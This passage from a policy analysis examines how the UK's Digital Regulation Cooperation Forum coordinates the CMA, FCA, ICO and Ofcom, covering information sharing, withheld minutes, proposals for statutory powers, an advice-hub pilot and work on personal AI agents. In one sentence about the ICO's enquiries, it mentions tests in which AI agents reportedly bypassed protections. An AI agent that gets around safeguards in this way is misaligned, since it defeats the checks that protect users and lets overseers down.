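That argument is persuasive for the biggest choices, but many disputes are smaller. Two regulators might disagree about how long an app should keep the messages it scans for fraud, when the law permits either period. Ministers are unlikely to legislate on a point like that, so companies have to hope the regulators compromise.

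### Sharing information

Regulators often compel companies to hand over information, and the law limits what regulators may do with it. Section 393 of the Communications Act 2003, for example, restricts what Ofcom may disclose about a particular business. If Ofcom used its powers to find out that scammers were active on an investment app's message board, it would need a legal exception, or "gateway", to pass the company's data to the FCA, and membership of the forum does not provide one.

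In 2021 the forum asked the government for statutory ways to share information, and for a requirement that regulators consult each other when one has expertise relevant to another's decision. In a July 2022 debate, republished as Parallel Parliament's *Digital Regulation* (2022), the minister Lord Parkinson described plans for several such measures. Three Acts now contain provisions of this kind.

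| Act | Regulator | What the Act provides |
|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act 2023 | Ofcom | Widens the section 393 gateways for online safety work and requires Ofcom to consult the ICO on its codes of practice |
| Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | CMA | Requires the CMA to consult the other three members about some uses of its digital markets powers |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | ICO | Requires the ICO to consult other regulators about how its work may affect growth, innovation and competition |

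A duty to consult doesn't require regulators to agree. If the ICO objects to a remedy that would open up a platform's data, the CMA must listen but can still go ahead. The information-sharing gateways also apply between individual regulators and for particular purposes, so staff still have to check whether they may share a given document.

### Goodwill and staff

Two academics, Andrew Murray and Elena Abrusci, told the Lords committee that under a voluntary arrangement members might avoid long-term commitments and the forum could dissolve with little notice. The terms of reference have since introduced a notice period, and no member has left in six years. But a regulator can still withdraw its staff from a project when it has more urgent work.

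A shortage of specialists would be harder to fix with legislation. The regulators told the committee they could not match large technology companies' salaries. Will Hayter of the CMA said each regulator could have "10 people beavering away" on a single new technology, which would be an irresponsible use of scarce staff. A legal duty to lend people to the forum would not produce more experts, and might take some away from enforcement. Legal status would let the forum hire its own staff, though probably on public-sector pay.

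### The withheld minutes

In November 2021 a member of the public asked Ofcom for the minutes of meetings about the forum. Ofcom had minutes from two meetings of the four chief executives, in July and October that year, and from three meetings between the forum's directors and culture department officials. It refused to release any of them. The forum's individual projects did not keep minutes.

Ofcom relied on section 36 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which exempts information whose release would be likely to prejudice "the effective conduct of public affairs". The exemption applies only if the public interest favours secrecy. Ofcom accepted that releasing the minutes would make its work and its dealings with other regulators more transparent. But it argued that the chief executives needed a "safe space" for the early stages of policy, and that the threat of disclosure would discourage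 regulators from exchanging information. It made a similar argument about the meetings with officials.

This is reasonable for unfinished policy. The head of the ICO might not admit doubts about a rule if a company's lawyers could later quote them. It is less convincing for the rest of the minutes, which Ofcom said covered communications, skills and the general organisation of the forum. Ofcom did not explain why it had to withhold those parts too.

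The route of appeal is also awkward because a requester who is unhappy with Ofcom's decision can complain to the ICO, whose head attends the chief executives' meetings. A tribunal can review the ICO's decision, but few people would go to a tribunal to obtain minutes.

Each regulator answers to Parliament for its own work, and select committees can question its officials about the forum, as the Lords committee did in 2021. No committee has the specific job of scrutinising the forum. The forum also has informal contact with Parliament, such as a breakfast it co-hosted in June 2026 with a cross-party group of parliamentarians interested in AI, according to the DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI* (2026).

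### Should the forum have legal powers?

The forum was among the first to ask for legislation. In a DRCF paper of 4 May 2021, its three founders acknowledged the "potential limitations of a voluntary approach", according to a House of Lords Library briefing. They suggested that Parliament give digital regulators matching secondary duties, such as promoting benefits for consumers and citizens, and duties to consult and cooperate. They did not want a new body above them, and the forum told the Lords committee later that year that such a body would create more coordination work.

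In December 2021 the committee recommended making the forum a statutory Digital Regulation Board with the power to resolve conflicts between its members. Independent non-executives would sit on the board, one of them as a chair accountable to Parliament, according to UK Parliament's *Digital regulation still not joined up and effective enough*. The committee also wanted more regulators to become full members and a joint committee of both Houses to scrutinise the board. It opposed merging the regulators because the result might be unmanageable.

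The government rejected the board in March 2022. It argued that a body with powers to direct regulators might "confuse issues of regulator independence and accountability". It also opposed the joint committee, which it thought would duplicate existing committees' work. Baroness Stowell, who by then chaired the Lords committee, welcomed the government's support for more joined-up working. In Wired-Gov's *Government responds to Committee's report on digital regulation*, she stressed parliamentary scrutiny but did not mention the board.

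In the dispute over scanning private messages for scams, a board with the power to direct regulators could have chosen between Ofcom's and the ICO's approaches, if both were lawful, and given companies an answer. But if the ICO thought the board's choice broke data protection law, it would have to defy either the board or its own reading of the law. People whose messages a company had scanned could still go to court, and Parliament would find it harder to tell which body was responsible for any mistake. The government therefore had a strong case against such a power.

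Its case against the rest of the proposal was weaker. An independent chair could bring the regulators together and publish an account of any dispute they failed to settle, without taking decisions away from them. Lord Vaizey, a member of the committee, said in the July 2022 debate that he had once brought Ofcom and the ICO together to deal with nuisance calls, and that this had produced a much more effective response (Parallel Parliament). A chair with no power to give orders might sometimes do the same.

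Lord Parkinson also defended the voluntary model as quicker, because statutory bodies can be "cumbersome to create and operate". The time needed to create a statutory body matters less now than it did in 2020, because the forum already exists. Leaving conflicts to ministers can also be slow. Firms had warned the FCA about the marketing rules for targeted support by June 2025, and nine months later the Treasury was still promising legislation.

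Ministers have continued to deal with regulators one at a time. In January 2026, two cabinet ministers wrote to 19 regulators asking each for a plan to support safe AI innovation and for yearly progress reports, according to DSIT and DBT's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*. These reports may make each regulator more accountable, but they do not provide a way to settle disagreements between regulators.

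### The 2021 joint statement

The joint statement that the CMA and the ICO issued in May 2021 addressed a conflict between privacy and competition. Google planned to remove from its Chrome browser the third-party cookies that let advertisers track people across websites. That could improve privacy, but it could also leave Google's advertising rivals with less data while Google kept its own. If the two regulators had worked separately, one might have encouraged a change that the other opposed.

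It is hard to say how much credit the forum deserves, because regulators were already cooperating in pairs. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021), Kate Davies of Ofcom described work with the ICO on protecting children who use video-sharing platforms. She hoped the two regulators would have "joined the dots" without the forum, but said they now discussed overlaps while writing their guidance instead of afterwards. Hayter told the same committee that such cooperation could have happened before, but that the chief executives' commitment had made it much more likely.

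### The AI and Digital Hub

The AI and Digital Hub pilot tested whether four regulators could give a company one answer. A company with an innovative digital product could ask a question that involved at least two of them. One regulator led the drafting, and every regulator involved had to approve the reply.

The Hub received 30 applications. It gave nine organisations full responses and another 11 partial help, according to the DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025). It aimed to reply within eight weeks (56 days), but the accepted applications took between 93 and 169 days. The DRCF attributed the delays to the regulators' different approval procedures and unfinished guidance, and to the time needed to arrange meetings and refine companies' questions.

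The regulators also differed over how much risk to take when giving advice. Each accepted applicant received a reply covering every issue on which the regulators could take a position, which implies that some issues were left out. The DRCF acknowledged that its responses were not yet fully cohesive. Sharing early drafts helped because the regulators found their disagreements sooner.

The advice was informal and not binding. It could not guarantee that a product was lawful, or that a regulator would not take a different view later. A reply would have helped the owner of the investment app understand the FCA's and the ICO's thinking, but it would not have been a defence if the app broke the law.

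Including preparation, the pilot cost £1,269,248, or about £63,000 for each of the 20 organisations it helped. The second figure overstates the cost per beneficiary, because other companies could read the eight anonymised case studies and the regulators learned from the work. Independent evaluators hired by the DRCF found that participants understood their obligations better and had saved time and money. One company had made the UK a priority market after receiving advice. The evaluators recommended continuing the Hub on a modestly larger scale and adding services such as "regulatory sprints".

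### Personal AI agents

The four regulators' work on personal AI agents in autumn 2026 shows more clearly what they can do together and what each has to do alone. Their joint statement of 30 October described how existing law applies to agents and how the regulators would continue to collaborate (DRCF). They updated ministers on this work in a DRCF letter on 16 November.

The regulators wanted companies to approach them "early and openly" before launching an agent. Some had done so, but *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) reports the regulators' complaint that engagement "has not been consistently early or open". The regulators' letter put public pressure on these companies but gave the regulators no new power over them.

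The regulators still enforced their rules separately. Meta told the CMA about its plans for Muse several weeks before the launch, and after discussions Meta changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer to consumers. The CMA said it would review how Muse worked in practice and act if necessary. The ICO, the FCA and Ofcom would each have to deal with any breach of their own rules.

The ICO had also begun its own work. In October it asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests in which agents had reportedly bypassed protections. It also opened a six-week call for evidence to help it write guidance and a statutory code, according to Neely's *AI agents* (2026).

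The regulators did share some practical work. The CMA and the ICO published joint tips for people thinking of using an agent. The CMA also worked with the other members to set up a form for reporting problems with consumer rights, privacy or payments, so users do not have to work out which regulator to tell.

Loosemore praises the regulators but criticises the government because, in his view, it has not published a position on agents that use public services on people's behalf. An agent that fills in a benefits claim, for example, raises questions about appeals and redress that go beyond consumer protection. The forum can point out such gaps, but only ministers can decide how public services should deal with agents.

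### Outside assessments

Schlesinger and Kretschmer (2026) concluded from their interviews that statutory regulators can work across their boundaries and pool knowledge, and that regulating each sector separately no longer suits digital markets. Their article is part of a project that runs from 2023 to 2028, according to *Regulatory Innovation* (2025), a page by CREATe, their research centre at the University of Glasgow.

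Their unusual access let them study how the forum works internally, which published documents rarely show. That access also depended on the trust of the people they studied, who had reasons to think well of the forum. Interviews can show that staff value working together, but they are weaker evidence that companies behave better as a result.

Cramer's *Collaborative Oversight* compared forums in the UK, Australia, Canada, Ireland and the Netherlands, using public documents. She found the British forum the most transparent and the Irish one the least. None of the five had yet produced joint regulation. She also thought the forums paid too much attention to AI as a technology and should concentrate on the business models of the companies they regulate.

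Her finding about joint regulation is important, but it does not mean that the forums have failed. The British forum cannot regulate, so its influence would show up in its members' separate decisions, which are difficult to trace from public documents. Cramer suggests that formal memoranda of understanding would give forums a better basis for coordinated action. Such memoranda could help with routine information sharing, but they cannot give a regulator powers it does not have in law.

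None of these studies can show what the CMA, the FCA, the ICO and Ofcom would have done since 2020 without a forum. They might have cooperated less, or continued to cooperate in pairs and produced much of the same work. Comparing countries does not solve the problem, because all five countries in Cramer's study have forums and their regulators enforce different laws.

### Australia and the European Union

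Australia's Digital Platform Regulators Forum, or DP-REG, is a looser version of the British model. It brings together the regulators for competition, communications, privacy and online safety. Under its published terms, each member pays its own costs, the chair rotates, and the regulators' heads meet twice a year instead of quarterly. A secretariat supports the chair, and the terms do not provide for a chief executive. Like the DRCF, DP-REG cannot bind its members. The British regulators have therefore spent more on staff and administration without giving their forum any more legal power.

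In *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer*, Zenner and Koomen (2026) propose that the European Union set up its own version of the forum in 2027. It would include existing EU bodies for data protection, online platforms, AI and other subjects, and the European Commission would chair it but have no vote. Changes to EU law would give it a legal basis, which the British forum lacks.

Zenner and Koomen like the model because it is cheap, quick to set up and hard to oppose. But they accept that it would have no binding authority and would not fix the EU's weak enforcement. They see it as a way to build trust and shared methods before the EU creates an agency that can investigate and fine the largest companies. The UK has less need for such an agency because the forum's members already have these powers.
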